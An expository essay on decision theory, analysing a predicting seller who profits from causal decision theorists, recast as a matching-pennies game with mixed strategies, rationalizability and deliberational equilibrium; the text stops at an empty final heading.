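# A predicting seller as an opponent in a game: mixed strategies, deliberation and whether causal reasoners are exploited

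## The seller's offer and why a causal reasoner accepts it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when he is unsure what his acts will bring about. The usual advice is to maximise expected value, which means choosing the act whose possible outcomes have the highest total value when each is weighted by its probability. This leaves open which probabilities to use. The answer makes little difference to most everyday choices, but it can matter a good deal when somebody has already predicted the choice and acted on the prediction. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a seller who does this for profit. She offers a buyer two boxes, having put money only in those she expects him to leave. A buyer who follows causal decision theory, probably the most popular view of which probabilities to use, buys a box and on average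 loses money. Since the buyer and seller want opposite things, the offer also looks like a game. Game theorists have long had advice for a player whose opponent is trying to guess his next move, but whether the buyer can use it is disputed.

The dispute over probabilities goes back to a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A chooser sees $1,000 in a transparent box and may take either an opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has put $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted that he would take it alone, and nothing if she predicted that he would take both. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by their conditional value, the expected payoff given that the agent performs the act. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an expected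 payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000, so an evidential reasoner takes one. Causal decision theory ranks acts by their causal value, the expected payoff computed from the agent's present, unconditional beliefs about whatever the act cannot influence. The contents of the opaque box are already fixed, and whatever they are, both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque one, so a causal reasoner takes both. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, drew this distinction and argued that causal value should guide choice.

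### The terms of sale

The seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday she predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. So if she predicted he would buy one box, only the other contains money, and if she predicted he would buy neither, both do. Seller and buyer agree that her predictions are right 75% of the time, whichever option he chooses. The buyer knows all the rules and is risk-neutral, so he values a sure 50 cents and an even chance of a dollar equally.

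The buyer must also have no unpredictable coin, meaning a randomising device whose outcome the seller cannot foresee. Oesterheld and Conitzer impose this condition so that the seller can predict the buyer's choice, and they think many real choosers satisfy it. Their clearest example is a deterministic computer program whose source code the seller has. With such a buyer, the seller can easily produce the exact probabilities in the offer. She runs her copy of the program to see what it will do, then tosses a coin of her own twice. Unless both tosses come up tails, she fills the boxes according to what she saw. If both are tails, she uses a third toss to pick one of the program's other two acts and fills the boxes as if she had predicted that act. She is then right 75% of the time, with a 12.5% chance of each possible mistake.

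### Two prices for the same box

Suppose the buyer takes B1. Three times in four the seller saw it coming, and B1 is empty. The fourth time she expected him to take B2 or to buy nothing, and in both of those cases she put $3 in B1. The conditional value of buying B1 is therefore

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25,

and the same goes for B2. Over a thousand sales the seller can expect to collect $1,000 and part with $750. An evidential buyer compares −$0.25 with the zero he gets by walking away, and walks away.

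A causal buyer starts from the fact that nothing he does today can move yesterday's money. He asks how likely each box is to be full by his present lights, without supposing that he is about to buy it. Let p1 be the probability he gives to the seller's having predicted B1, p2 the probability that she predicted B2, and p0 the probability that she predicted no purchase. She must have predicted one of the three, so p0 + p1 + p2 = 1. B1 is full unless she predicted B1, which gives it a probability of p0 + p2 of being full. B2 is full with probability p0 + p1. Now add the two:

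(p0 + p2) + (p0 + p1) = 1 + p0 ≥ 1.

Two numbers that sum to at least 1 cannot both be less than ½. So the buyer must give at least one box a probability of ½ or more of being full, and the causal value of buying that box is at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Declining has a causal value of zero, so he buys.

The worst case is fifty cents, when he assigns probability ½ to her having predicted that he would buy B1 and ½ to her having predicted B2. With any other beliefs, at least one box looks better than that. If he is 80% sure that she predicted B1, he thinks B2 is full with probability at least 0.8, and buying it has a causal value of at least 0.8 × $3 − $1 = $1.40. But the seller is good at predicting purchases made for this kind of reason.

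This proof doesn't use the seller's accuracy, though the buyer accepts the 75% figure from the start. The forum essay *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* says that a causal reasoner cannot believe that reliable predictors of himself exist, which seems to me too strong a reading of this offer.

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that once the buyer has paid, he views the deal as the seller does. He then knows which box he took, updates on it, and concludes that the box is empty with probability 0.75. He can foresee this regret while he is choosing, but he leaves the belief out of his calculation because his choice does not affect what is in the boxes.

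Defenders of the buyer can raise two objections. The first is that the proof gives him a single probability for each prediction, and he might not have one. Suppose he entertains two probability distributions, one on which the seller predicted B1 with probability 0.9 and B2 with 0.1, and another with those figures reversed. If he rates each purchase by whichever distribution is worse for it, each box has an expected value of 0.1 × $3 − $1 = −$0.70, and he declines both, while still taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer count this among the more promising repairs, and Borchert (2023), who works with imprecise beliefs of this kind, thinks the considerations extend to their case. But the repair changes the theory, which ordinarily assumes one distribution. The second objection comes from Schwarz, a causal decision theorist who sees no appeal in the idea that buying a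 box is right. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, he complains that the calculation uses the beliefs the buyer had before he began to deliberate, whereas an act ought to look best at the time of choice. How far that helps depends on how deliberation changes the buyer's beliefs.

### How accurate the seller must be

The scheme can also work with prizes other than $3 and accuracies other than 75%. If the price stays at $1, the prize is z and the seller's accuracy is a, two conditions must hold for the scheme to work.

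The causal buyer must want to buy whatever he believes. The proof guarantees him a box with a causal value of at least ½z − 1, which is positive when z > 2. The seller must also profit from the sale. She pays out only when she has mispredicted, with probability 1 − a, so her expected profit is 1 − (1 − a)z, which is positive when z < 1/(1 − a). Together:

2 < z < 1/(1 − a).

A prize can fall between the limits exactly when 1/(1 − a) > 2, that is, when a > ½. At 75% accuracy, the prize can be anywhere between $2 and $4. Oesterheld and Conitzer write the accuracy as ½ + ε and give the range as $2 to $2/(1 − 2ε). This is the same range, because substituting a = ½ + ε gives 1/(1 − a) = 1/(½ − ε) = 2/(1 − 2ε).

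| Seller's accuracy | Prize must lie between | Expected profit per sale as the prize nears $2 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | $2.00 and $2.04 | $0.02 |
| 60% | $2.00 and $2.50 | $0.20 |
| 75% | $2.00 and $4.00 | $0.50 |
| 90% | $2.00 and $10.00 | $0.80 |

The seller needs to be right only slightly more than half the time. She could be right half the time by guessing at random, knowing only that the buyer will take one of the two boxes. The objection that near-perfect prediction of people is science fiction therefore has little force. A perfect predictor would never pay out, so every sale would cost the buyer his dollar.

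### Where the case came from

The offer derives from a story about a man who meets Death in Damascus, hears that Death is coming for him the next day, and flees to Aleppo, where Death had expected to find him. Gibbard and Harper took the story from the literature of the 1930s (Somerset Maugham has a version in his play *Sheppey*) and turned it into a decision problem. In their *Death in Damascus*, Death draws up an appointment book weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and the man dies if and only if the book names the city he is in. The more confident he becomes that he will go to Aleppo, the better Damascus looks, and vice versa. Philosophers call this decision instability. But the man can only choose between the two cities, and it is hard to blame a theory for a loss that no choice reliably avoids.

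Spencer and Wells supplied the third option in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, drawing particularly on earlier work by Arif Ahmed. Their Frustrater offers an envelope holding $40 and two boxes that together hold $100. If he predicted that the agent would take one box, he put the whole $100 in the other. If he predicted the envelope, he put $50 in each box. The causal values of the boxes always sum to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more and beats the envelope, by nearly the same argument as in the seller's offer. Yet an agent who takes a box will usually find it empty. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer stress how hard it is to hold, as some decision theorists do, that one should take the envelope here but both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Solomon defends the causalist in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* by arguing that a risk-averse agent may prefer the safe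 $40. The seller's offer blocks that reply by stipulating that the buyer is risk-neutral, but it cannot make a reader's intuitions about the case risk-neutral.

Around this time, several people were looking for ways to make causal reasoners lose money. Stuart Armstrong described a game in which a player says "zero", says "one" or leaves. If a predictor has foreseen his word, he loses 1 unit and plays again. If she has not, he gains 3 units. A causal reasoner always values at least one of the words at ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 or more, so he never leaves. Demski, in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, added a side bet to Death in Damascus. The traveller pays 1 unit for a bet that returns 3 if he survives, which looks good at even odds. Once he has acted, he expects to die and sells the bet back for half a unit, so he loses half a unit whether he lives or not. Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*,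 argued that an agent who knows he will follow the theory would rather accept a flat $35 than face the Frustrater, although the envelope guarantees him $40. Ahmed, in *Frustration and Delay*, presents a choice between two boxes in which a causal reasoner turns down a free $1,000 because taking it means choosing his box five minutes later. Oesterheld and Conitzer's version is simpler, because it needs only one decision, in which the buyer loses a dollar he could have kept.

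### Losing money and earning less

Causal decision theorists have long known that they leave Newcomb's problem poorer than their rivals. They reply that it is "an unusual case that rewards irrationality", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* puts it. Spencer and Wells explain that people who take one box nearly always choose in a room containing over $1 million, while people who take both nearly always choose in a room containing $1,000. The second group did as well as they could with the money available to them.

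Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that earning less proves little on its own. For any decision theory, one can invent a problem that rewards people for following a different one, so no theory earns the most in every problem. But they point out that this doesn't provide a general way to make someone lose money when he could have kept what he had. They add that someone who would answer Newcomb's problem wrongly loses nothing if he never faces it, whereas a buyer who volunteers to lose money to someone else gives that person a motive to arrange the situation.

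The practical reason does more to explain why the case matters than to show that the buyer is irrational. The other reason is better, but its force cannot come from the payoff being negative. If we deduct $40 from every payoff in the Frustrater, the envelope is worth nothing and an empty box costs $40, yet a risk-neutral agent ranks the acts as before. Its force comes from how the acts compare given what is already in the boxes. In Newcomb's problem, someone who took both boxes would have done worse by taking one, whatever the predictor had done. In the seller's offer, three out of four buyers would have done better by declining, even with the contents of the boxes unchanged, so they cannot blame their loss on the situation they faced.

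The causalist can answer that those same buyers would have done better still with the other box. A person who declines also has something to regret, because given that he declines, each box is full with probability at least 0.75, and buying either would have had an expected payoff of at least $1.25. That is a fair point about the boxes, but a buyer who regularly acts on it, in a way the seller can foresee, does not get the $1.25.

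When Oesterheld announced the paper on an online forum, a reader who teaches game theory was puzzled that the buyer doesn't toss a coin. Faced with a seller who could predict the choice three times in four, this reader would flip a fair coin to choose between the boxes, and the seller could then no longer predict the choice that accurately.

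## The offer written as a game: matching pennies with the option to decline

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. One player wins a dollar from the other if the coins match and loses a dollar if they differ. The textbook strategy is to toss the coin, because a player who always shows heads will soon lose money, and so will a player whose opponent can read his face. The seller's offer has nearly the same structure, since she wants her prediction to match the buyer's choice and the buyer wants it to miss. The main difference is that the buyer may also refuse to play.

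### Mixing against an opponent who finds out

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, use matching pennies to show why two players cannot both predict a definite choice by the other. Suppose two deterministic programs each have a copy of the other's code. If the one that wins on a match is going to show heads, the other predicts this and shows tails. But the first can predict that too, so it shows tails, which contradicts the assumption that it will show heads. Assuming it will show tails also leads to a contradiction.

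Game theorists avoid the contradiction by allowing mixed strategies, which assign probabilities to acts. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Matching pennies has exactly one. If the player who wants a match shows heads more than half the time, her opponent does best by always showing tails, and then she would do better to show tails herself. The same argument, with heads and tails swapped, applies if she shows heads less than half the time. So in equilibrium she shows each side half the time, and by similar reasoning so does he.

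A player whose opponent has a 50% chance each of choosing heads or tails does equally well with heads, tails or any mixture, so his own payoff gives him no reason to prefer the even mixture that the equilibrium requires. This is partly why game theorists still disagree about what the probabilities in a mixed strategy represent.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, had a more practical reason for mixing. It protects a player whose opponent might find out his strategy. Reny and Robson call this the "classical concealment role" of mixing in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*. An opponent who finds out that the player will show heads can beat him, but one who finds out that he will toss a fair coin still doesn't know which side will come up.

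A player's security level is the highest expected payoff he can guarantee whatever his opponent does. In matching pennies, someone who must choose heads or tails can guarantee no better than losing $1, while someone who tosses a coin can guarantee an average of zero. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the highest average gain one player can guarantee equals the lowest average loss the other can guarantee. This amount is called the value of the game. Karlin and Peres (2015) point out in *Game Theory, Alive* that both guarantees hold even if each player knows the other's strategy.

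Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, wrote Death in Damascus as a zero-sum game. The man gets −100 if he meets Death and 0 if he escapes. Harper assumes that Death can predict which mixed strategy the man will choose, but not the outcome of the coin or other device he uses to randomize. If the man lets a fair coin choose his city, his expected payoff is −50 wherever Death looks for him. If he instead goes to Damascus with probability 0.6, Death can wait there and lower his expected payoff to −60.

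### The payoff matrix

In the seller's offer, an empty box costs the buyer his dollar, and a full one gives him $3 for it, a gain of $2. If the seller predicted no purchase, both boxes are full. The buyer's payoffs are therefore:

| Buyer's strategy | Seller predicted B1 | Seller predicted B2 | Seller predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy B2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |
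| Buy B1 or B2 with probability ½ each | $0.50 | $0.50 | $2 |

One strategy strictly dominates another if it pays more whatever the opponent does. Neither purchase dominates declining, because each loses a dollar if the seller predicted it, but an even mixture of the two does. It pays ½ × (−$1) + ½ × $2 = $0.50 if she predicted either box, and $2 if she predicted no purchase. More generally, if the buyer takes B1 with probability q and B2 otherwise, he can expect 2 − 3q dollars if she predicted B1 and 3q − 1 dollars if she predicted B2. Both are positive, and the mixture dominates declining, whenever q is between one third and two thirds.

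In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes dominates taking only one, so a person who takes both can say in advance which act will turn out better. The buyer knows only that at least one box is full, and which box he should prefer depends on what he believes about the seller.

The matrix does not include the seller's 75% accuracy, which describes how often each column goes with each row. Game theorists normally work out such frequencies from what the players want, but Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate this one.

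### Why no belief favours declining

An act is a best reply to a belief if no other act has a higher expected payoff given that belief. Pearce (1984) proved in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* that, in a game with finitely many acts, an act is not a best reply to any belief exactly when some mixed strategy strictly dominates it.

Half of this is easy to prove. If a mixture pays more than some act in every column, it has a higher expected payoff than that act whatever the player believes about the columns. The mixture's expected payoff is an average of the expected payoffs of the acts in it, so at least one of those acts does at least as well as the mixture, and therefore better than the dominated act.

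Conversely, if an act is never the player's best reply, whatever he believes, then some mixed strategy dominates it. Imagine a zero-sum game in which he scores his own payoff minus the payoff that act would have given him. Whatever mixture of columns his opponent chooses, he has a reply with a positive expected score, so the value of this game is positive. He therefore has a mixed strategy with a positive expected score in every column, and that strategy dominates the act.

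The proof that a causal buyer always buys is the easy half of Pearce's theorem, applied to the even mixture. In the notation used earlier, with p0 for the probability that the seller predicted no purchase, the causal values of the two boxes are 3(p0 + p2) − 1 and 3(p0 + p1) − 1. Their sum is 1 + 3p0, so their average is 0.5 + 1.5p0. The even mixture has the same expected payoff, because it pays $0.50 with probability 1 − p0 and $2 with probability p0:

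0.5(1 − p0) + 2p0 = 0.5 + 1.5p0.

At least one box must be worth as much as the average of the two, which is never below $0.50. The buyer can follow this argument without a coin, since it only requires averaging two numbers.

Dean's lecture slides *Rationalizability* (2017) illustrate the theorem with an example that happens to have the buyer's payoffs, without the column for no purchase. If p is the probability that the opponent plays the left-hand column, the player's three acts are worth 3p − 1, 0 and 2 − 3p. The first and last are both worth 0.5 at p = ½, and at any other p one of them is worth more than that, so the act worth 0 is never best. Dean adds that the theorem depends on allowing a player to believe that his opponents' acts are correlated, which doesn't matter here because the buyer has only one opponent.

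So no evidence of the seller's skill can make declining causally best. If the buyer reads the records of ten thousand sales and finds that she has never been wrong, he may change how likely he thinks it is that she predicted B1, and therefore which box he prefers. But whatever probabilities he ends up with, one box will still be worth at least $0.50 to him.

Game theorists reject a dominated act for two reasons, and neither gives the causalist a second argument for buying. The first is that the player could use the mixture instead and do better whatever his opponent does. The buyer can't, because the terms of the offer deny him an unpredictable coin. The second is that, whatever the player believes about his opponent, one of his unmixed acts looks better than the dominated one. This reason applies without a coin, but it repeats the causal argument, which holds the buyer's beliefs about the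 boxes fixed while he compares the acts.

In most games it hardly matters which reason one gives, since by Pearce's theorem they rule out the same acts. It matters here because a buyer without a coin can't guarantee himself $0.50. He might lose a dollar on either purchase, so the most he can guarantee is zero, by declining. A buyer who cares only about his security level should therefore decline if he has no coin and mix if he has one. The cautious buyer described earlier, who rates each purchase by the worst of several probability distributions, reasons in much the same way.

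### The equilibrium for two kinds of seller

The seller's equilibrium strategy depends on what she wants. Suppose she cares only about being right. Declining is strictly dominated, so the buyer never declines in a Nash equilibrium. The seller therefore never predicts that he will, since she would always be wrong. The game is then matching pennies, with boxes in place of heads and tails. If the buyer favoured B1, she would always predict B1, and he would do better by switching to B2. So he must buy each box with probability ½. She must also predict each with probability ½, or he would always buy the one she predicted less often.

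Now suppose she wants profit. She makes $1 when she sells an empty box and loses $2 when she sells a full one. Against a buyer who mixes evenly, predicting B1 earns her

½ × $1 + ½ × (−$2) = −$0.50,

and predicting B2 earns the same. Predicting no purchase is worse, at −$2, because then he is certain to get a full box. So she can't gain by departing from an even mixture of the first two predictions, and against that mixture either purchase is worth $0.50 to him. There is no other equilibrium, for the same reasons as before.

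With either kind of seller, therefore, buyer and seller each mix evenly between the boxes. The buyer gains $0.50 on average, and the hit rate, the share of cases in which her prediction matches what he does, is ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = 50%. The $0.50 is the buyer's security level when he can toss a coin, and also the least he could expect to gain according to the causal argument. These figures agree because the beliefs that make buying look least attractive, half on B1 and half on B2, are the probabilities a hostile seller would choose.

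Rational players need not arrive there, however. Pearce found that assuming only the players' rationality and information often allows more outcomes than the Nash equilibria. In the seller's offer, these assumptions rule out declining but allow either purchase. A buyer might take B1 because he thinks the seller predicted B2. He might think this because he believes she expects him to take B2, as he would if he thought she had predicted B1, and so on. Dean describes the same circular reasoning for matching pennies. Each step is rational, though one player is always wrong about the other.

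Fallenstein and colleagues describe one way that causal reasoners would reach equilibrium if they could ask about each other. In their model, programs can ask an oracle whether another program's probability of giving a certain output is above some threshold. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly at the threshold, in which case it may answer at random. They prove that programs which use this oracle to maximise causal value will play a Nash equilibrium, with the oracle's random answers taking the place of coin tosses. If buyer and seller were both programs of this kind, the seller could learn that the buyer would buy B1 with probability ½, but not whether he would buy it this time.

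The seller described earlier, who has the buyer's source code, is in a much better position because he has no copy of her and no source of randomness.

### A hit rate the game cannot produce

The offer stipulates a hit rate of 75%, but the equilibrium has a hit rate of 50%. Different strategies would not meet the stipulation, because the players' mixed strategies in an ordinary game are independent. The chance that the seller predicted B1 is therefore the same whether the buyer takes B1, takes B2 or declines. Let s1, s2 and s0 be the chances that she predicted B1, B2 and no purchase. These are also her hit rates for buyers who take B1, take B2 and decline. They must add up to 1, but the offer requires each to be 0.75, for a total of 2.25.

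So no pair of independent strategies can satisfy the terms of the offer, whether or not it is an equilibrium. The seller can be right 75% of the time overall if the buyer takes B1 three times in four and she always predicts B1. But then she is right whenever he takes B1 and wrong whenever he takes B2, so he would gain by taking B2 every time.

For her to be right 75% of the time about each act, her predictions must be correlated with what he does. Harper shows how a player can believe in such a correlation without giving up the usual assumption that neither player's choice affects the other's. The player is unsure which strategy his opponent has adopted, and treats his own choice as evidence about it. The correlation can be real, too. Imagine that half of all buyers habitually take B1 and half B2, and that the seller can tell which habit a buyer has three times in four. Her hit rate is then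 75% for each box. But any one of these buyers would do better to break his habit, since the other box is full at least 75% of the time and so worth at least 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25 to him. That rules out a Nash equilibrium. (Correlated equilibrium, a more permissive notion, does allow links between players' acts.)

The game-theoretic solution therefore answers a different problem from the one Oesterheld and Conitzer set. Their buyer would make an average of $0.50 if the seller could only guess, but they rule out the unpredictable coin that would force her to guess. All of her profit comes from predicting his choice better than she could if he mixed evenly. At a prize of $3, she loses an average of $0.50 per sale at 50% accuracy, breaks even at two thirds and gains $0.25 at 75%.

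A seller who wants profit and has no such edge would not make this offer. With a prize of z dollars, the game is worth ½z − 1 to the buyer, and a seller who can only guess loses that much on average on each sale. So a prize above $2, which she needs to attract every causal buyer, costs her money. If she cut the prize below $2, a buyer who thought she was equally likely to have predicted either box would decline.

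An open shop is therefore some evidence that the seller can predict her customers, assuming she runs her business competently. An evidential buyer can treat this as a reason to decline. A causal buyer can be just as confident that she can predict her customers, but by Pearce's theorem that belief never makes declining his best choice.

### The Frustrater's envelope

In the Frustrater case, which Spencer and Wells published before the seller's offer appeared, a sure $40 takes the place of declining. Solomon sets out the payoffs as a matrix, to which the last row here adds the even mixture:

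| Agent's strategy | Frustrater predicted A | Frustrater predicted B | Frustrater predicted the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Take A or B with probability ½ each | $50 | $50 | $50 |

The mixture beats the envelope by $10 in every column, so the envelope, like declining, is not a best reply to any belief. The margin for error is slightly smaller than in the seller's offer, since the mixture dominates only if the agent takes box A between 40% and 60% of the time. For an evidential reasoner, though, the conditional value of taking a box is only 0.05 × $100 + 0.05 × $50 = $7.50 if the Frustrater is right 90% of the time and his mistakes fall equally on the other two predictions, as Solomon supposes in one calculation.

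In equilibrium, the agent takes each box half the time and expects $50. A Frustrater who wants to predict correctly predicts each box half the time. One who only wants to limit the agent's winnings can also predict the envelope, because it then puts $50 in each box and the agent can get no more than $50. The seller can't limit the agent's winnings by predicting no purchase, because it would then have to put $3 in both boxes.

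The Frustrater also isn't running a business; he gives money away whether or not he can predict anyone, so his presence is no evidence that he predicts well. The seller's offer is more informative in this respect because it includes a reason for the predictor to exist.

Spencer and Wells assume that the agent can't play a mixed strategy, either because he can't randomise or because the Frustrater is good at catching people who do and punishes them severely. Their case needs this assumption because an agent who could toss an unpredictable coin without fear of punishment could expect $50, and would have little reason to take the envelope.

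They also offer an example without a predictor. A commuter can go home by ferry or by either of two highways. Each day one highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but which is which varies. Commuters tend to think alike, so whichever highway this one picks is probably the slow one. A commuter who holds his beliefs about the traffic fixed may always find one highway more attractive than the ferry, yet end up on the slow highway most evenings.

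Spencer and Wells favor the envelope, which no single act dominates, but they also endorse a strictly dominated option in a variant they call the Semi-Frustrater. An agent presses a white or a black button and receives what is in the matching box. One box holds $100, usually the one he doesn't pick, and he gets an extra $5 for pressing with his right hand. The predictor is right 90% of the time about right-handed presses but only 50% about left-handed ones. Wherever the $100 is, pressing a given button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left, so each left-handed press is strictly dominated. Yet the conditional value of a right-handed press is 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15, against 0.5 × $100 = $50 for a left-handed one. Spencer and Wells say he should use his left hand, although they acknowledge that the rule against strictly dominated options is standard in game theory.

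They still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and they explain the difference by asking whether causal value can guide the choice. They argue that it can do so only if the agent can know that some option has the highest causal value, and would still know this on the supposition that he takes it. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem meets this condition, but no option meets it with the Frustrater, because supposing that he will take box A makes box B look better.

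But the envelope fails the same test. An agent who supposes that he will take it should expect about $50 in each box, and so should wish he had taken one of them. The test therefore gives him a reason to distrust his causal values, but not yet a reason to choose the envelope. Spencer and Wells suggest that he use a different measure of expected value that can guide him, but they leave the details to a separate paper. A causalist who wants to keep the original measure has to say what the agent should believe about his own choice while he is still making it.

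## The buyer who deliberates until his beliefs settle

Like the man in Death in Damascus, a buyer who leans towards one box has reason to prefer the other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms worked out what happens to someone who keeps reasoning like this, most fully in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). In his model, each time the buyer works out which act looks best, he gains evidence about what he will probably do, and therefore about what the seller probably predicted.

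The model requires the buyer to have credences, or degrees of belief, about what he will do. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn have denied that an agent can sensibly have these while he is still deciding. But the buyer would still buy without them, because the proof that he buys uses only his beliefs about the seller.

### A round of deliberation

The buyer first computes the causal value of each act from his present beliefs about the boxes. He then averages these values, weighting each by his credence that he will perform the act. The average is what he currently expects from the whole transaction, and Skyrms calls it the status quo. Next he raises his credence in the acts that beat the average and lowers his credence in the others, since he expects to do what looks best. This changes his beliefs about what the seller predicted, which changes the causal values, so he repeats the process. He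 reaches a deliberational equilibrium when no act beats the average, because he then has no reason to revise his credences.

Skyrms allows many rules for adjusting the credences. One that Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, lists among the most frequently used is the Nash dynamics. Let an act's gain be the amount by which its causal value exceeds the average, or zero if it falls short. In a simple version of the rule, an act with credence p gets

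new p = (p + gain) / (1 + sum of all gains).

To apply this to the offer, we need to know how the seller errs. Suppose her mistakes fall equally on the two wrong predictions, as they do when she runs the buyer's program and tosses coins of her own. If the buyer's credence that he will buy B1 is c, the probability that she predicted B1 is 0.75c + 0.125(1 − c) = 0.125 + 0.625c. B1 is full otherwise, so its causal value is

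3(0.875 − 0.625c) − 1 = 1.625 − 1.875c.

The same formula holds for B2, and declining is always worth zero. A box's causal value therefore falls by about 19 cents for every ten-percentage-point increase in the buyer's confidence that he will buy it.

Suppose he starts with credence 0.6 that he will buy B1, 0.2 that he will buy B2 and 0.2 that he will decline. B1 is then worth $0.50 to him and B2 $1.25, so the average weighted by his credences is 0.6 × $0.50 + 0.2 × $1.25 = $0.55. Only B2 beats this average, by $0.70. His new credences are 0.60/1.70 ≈ 0.35 for B1, 0.90/1.70 ≈ 0.53 for B2 and 0.20/1.70 ≈ 0.12 for declining. He now thinks he will most likely buy B2, which makes B1 look better, so he moves partway back toward B1 in the second round.

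| Stage | Credence in B1, B2, declining | Causal value of B1 | Causal value of B2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | $0.50 | $1.25 | $0.55 |
| After one round | 0.35, 0.53, 0.12 | $0.96 | $0.63 | $0.67 |
| After two rounds | 0.50, 0.41, 0.09 | $0.69 | $0.85 | $0.70 |
| Equilibrium | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | $0.69 | $0.69 | $0.69 |

There is only one equilibrium. A box with no credence would be worth $1.625, which is more than the average could be, so both boxes must have some credence. Neither can be worth more than the average, so they must be worth the same and have the same credence. That credence is at most one half, so each box is worth at least $0.69. Declining is worth less, so its credence must eventually fall to zero. It falls slowly under this rule, and would still be about 0.7% after a hundred rounds.

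Schwarz complained that the case against the buyer relies on the beliefs he had before he began to deliberate. Deliberation makes buying look less attractive, since the expected gain from the better box falls from $1.25 to $0.69. But no belief about the seller can make declining look best, so deliberation can't either.

### Joyce and the unfinished calculation

Causal decision theorists took up Skyrms's model partly to answer Andy Egan's Murder Lesion case. In the version that *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (Joyce 2012) discusses, an assassin is deciding whether to shoot a despot. One person in five has a brain lesion that steadies the nerve but makes the hand shake. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss. Only one in ten people without it shoot, and they always hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and not shooting 0.

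If the assassin thinks he has a 20% chance of having the lesion, shooting has a causal value of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so he seems to have reason to shoot. But two thirds of people who shoot have the lesion. Egan concluded that shooting is rational under causal decision theory even though the assassin should expect to miss.

Joyce replies that the assassin hasn't finished thinking. He defends a principle he calls Full Information, which says that an agent should act on his causal values only if they reflect all the relevant evidence he can freely get about what his acts would cause. A blackjack player who can freely look at her second card shouldn't ask for another before looking. Likewise, when the assassin finds that he prefers shooting, he gains evidence that he will shoot, and so that he has the lesion. He must update on this evidence, compare the acts again, and repeat this until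 there is nothing more to learn. At that point he thinks he has a 25% chance of having the lesion, and shooting is worth 0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 10 = 0, the same as holding fire.

At that point, according to Joyce, the assassin may shoot, hold fire or toss a coin with any bias. More generally, an agent at equilibrium may choose any act that still has positive credence, or any mixture of such acts. The assassin knows that he will regret whichever act he decides on, but Joyce doesn't think this rules out either one. Before deciding, the assassin thinks there is a 25% chance that regret at shooting would be justified and a 75% chance that regret at holding fire would be. His causal values already weigh these possibilities, so considering the regret separately would count it twice.

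Under Full Information, the buyer may not stop at the first row of the table and take B2 because it looks like a bargain. He must deliberate until the boxes tie, and then he may buy either but may not decline. This makes the seller's offer a harder case for Joyce than Murder Lesion, the case he set out to answer. Someone who shares Egan's intuition about Murder Lesion can accept Joyce's theory and still choose not to shoot, but the theory doesn't allow the buyer to walk away, as some think he should.

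Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, doubts that the buyer has to reach equilibrium. He thinks causal value is a good guide at every stage of deliberation, so someone who stops early because more thinking isn't worth it should do what looks best at that point. A buyer who stopped at the first row would take B2, and one who stopped at the second would take B1. Armendt also suggests that anyone who can see that his deliberation will end in a tie can just pick one of the tied acts. This would save the buyer some time, but he would still spend his dollar.

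### Arntzenius and rational credences

Regret matters more to Arntzenius (2008), who in *No Regrets* draws a maxim from Edith Piaf's song: anyone who can tell in advance that she will regret a decision is not deciding rationally. In a case like Murder Lesion, she breaks this maxim whichever act she settles on. Arntzenius concludes that she should settle on neither and instead finish deliberating with her credences in equilibrium. He calls having those credences a mixed decision.

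He tentatively prefers this to the more natural reading, on which a mixed decision is a plan to let a chance device choose. People seldom have such a device, he points out, and a person who did have one would face a different problem with more options. His reading therefore suits a buyer who has no unpredictable coin. Arntzenius also shows that an equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many acts and situations and small changes in the buyer's credences never cause jumps in the revised ones. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map from the set of possible credences to itself leaves at least one point where it was. (This excludes a predictor who reacts abruptly to whether the buyer is certain.)

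On this view, decision theory evaluates the buyer's credences in his acts, not the acts themselves. Arntzenius admits that this is odd and he isn't entirely happy with it. The buyer is rational if he is evenly divided between the boxes, but the theory doesn't evaluate what he does next, which is what costs him money. Schwarz wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, and thinks those instructions should cover cases where every act would give the agent a reason to switch.

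The buyer has nothing to regret while he is evenly divided, but he can foresee that he will regret whichever box he buys. Piaf's maxim therefore holds for the state Arntzenius calls a decision, but not for the purchase.

### Why the buyer doesn't make 69 cents

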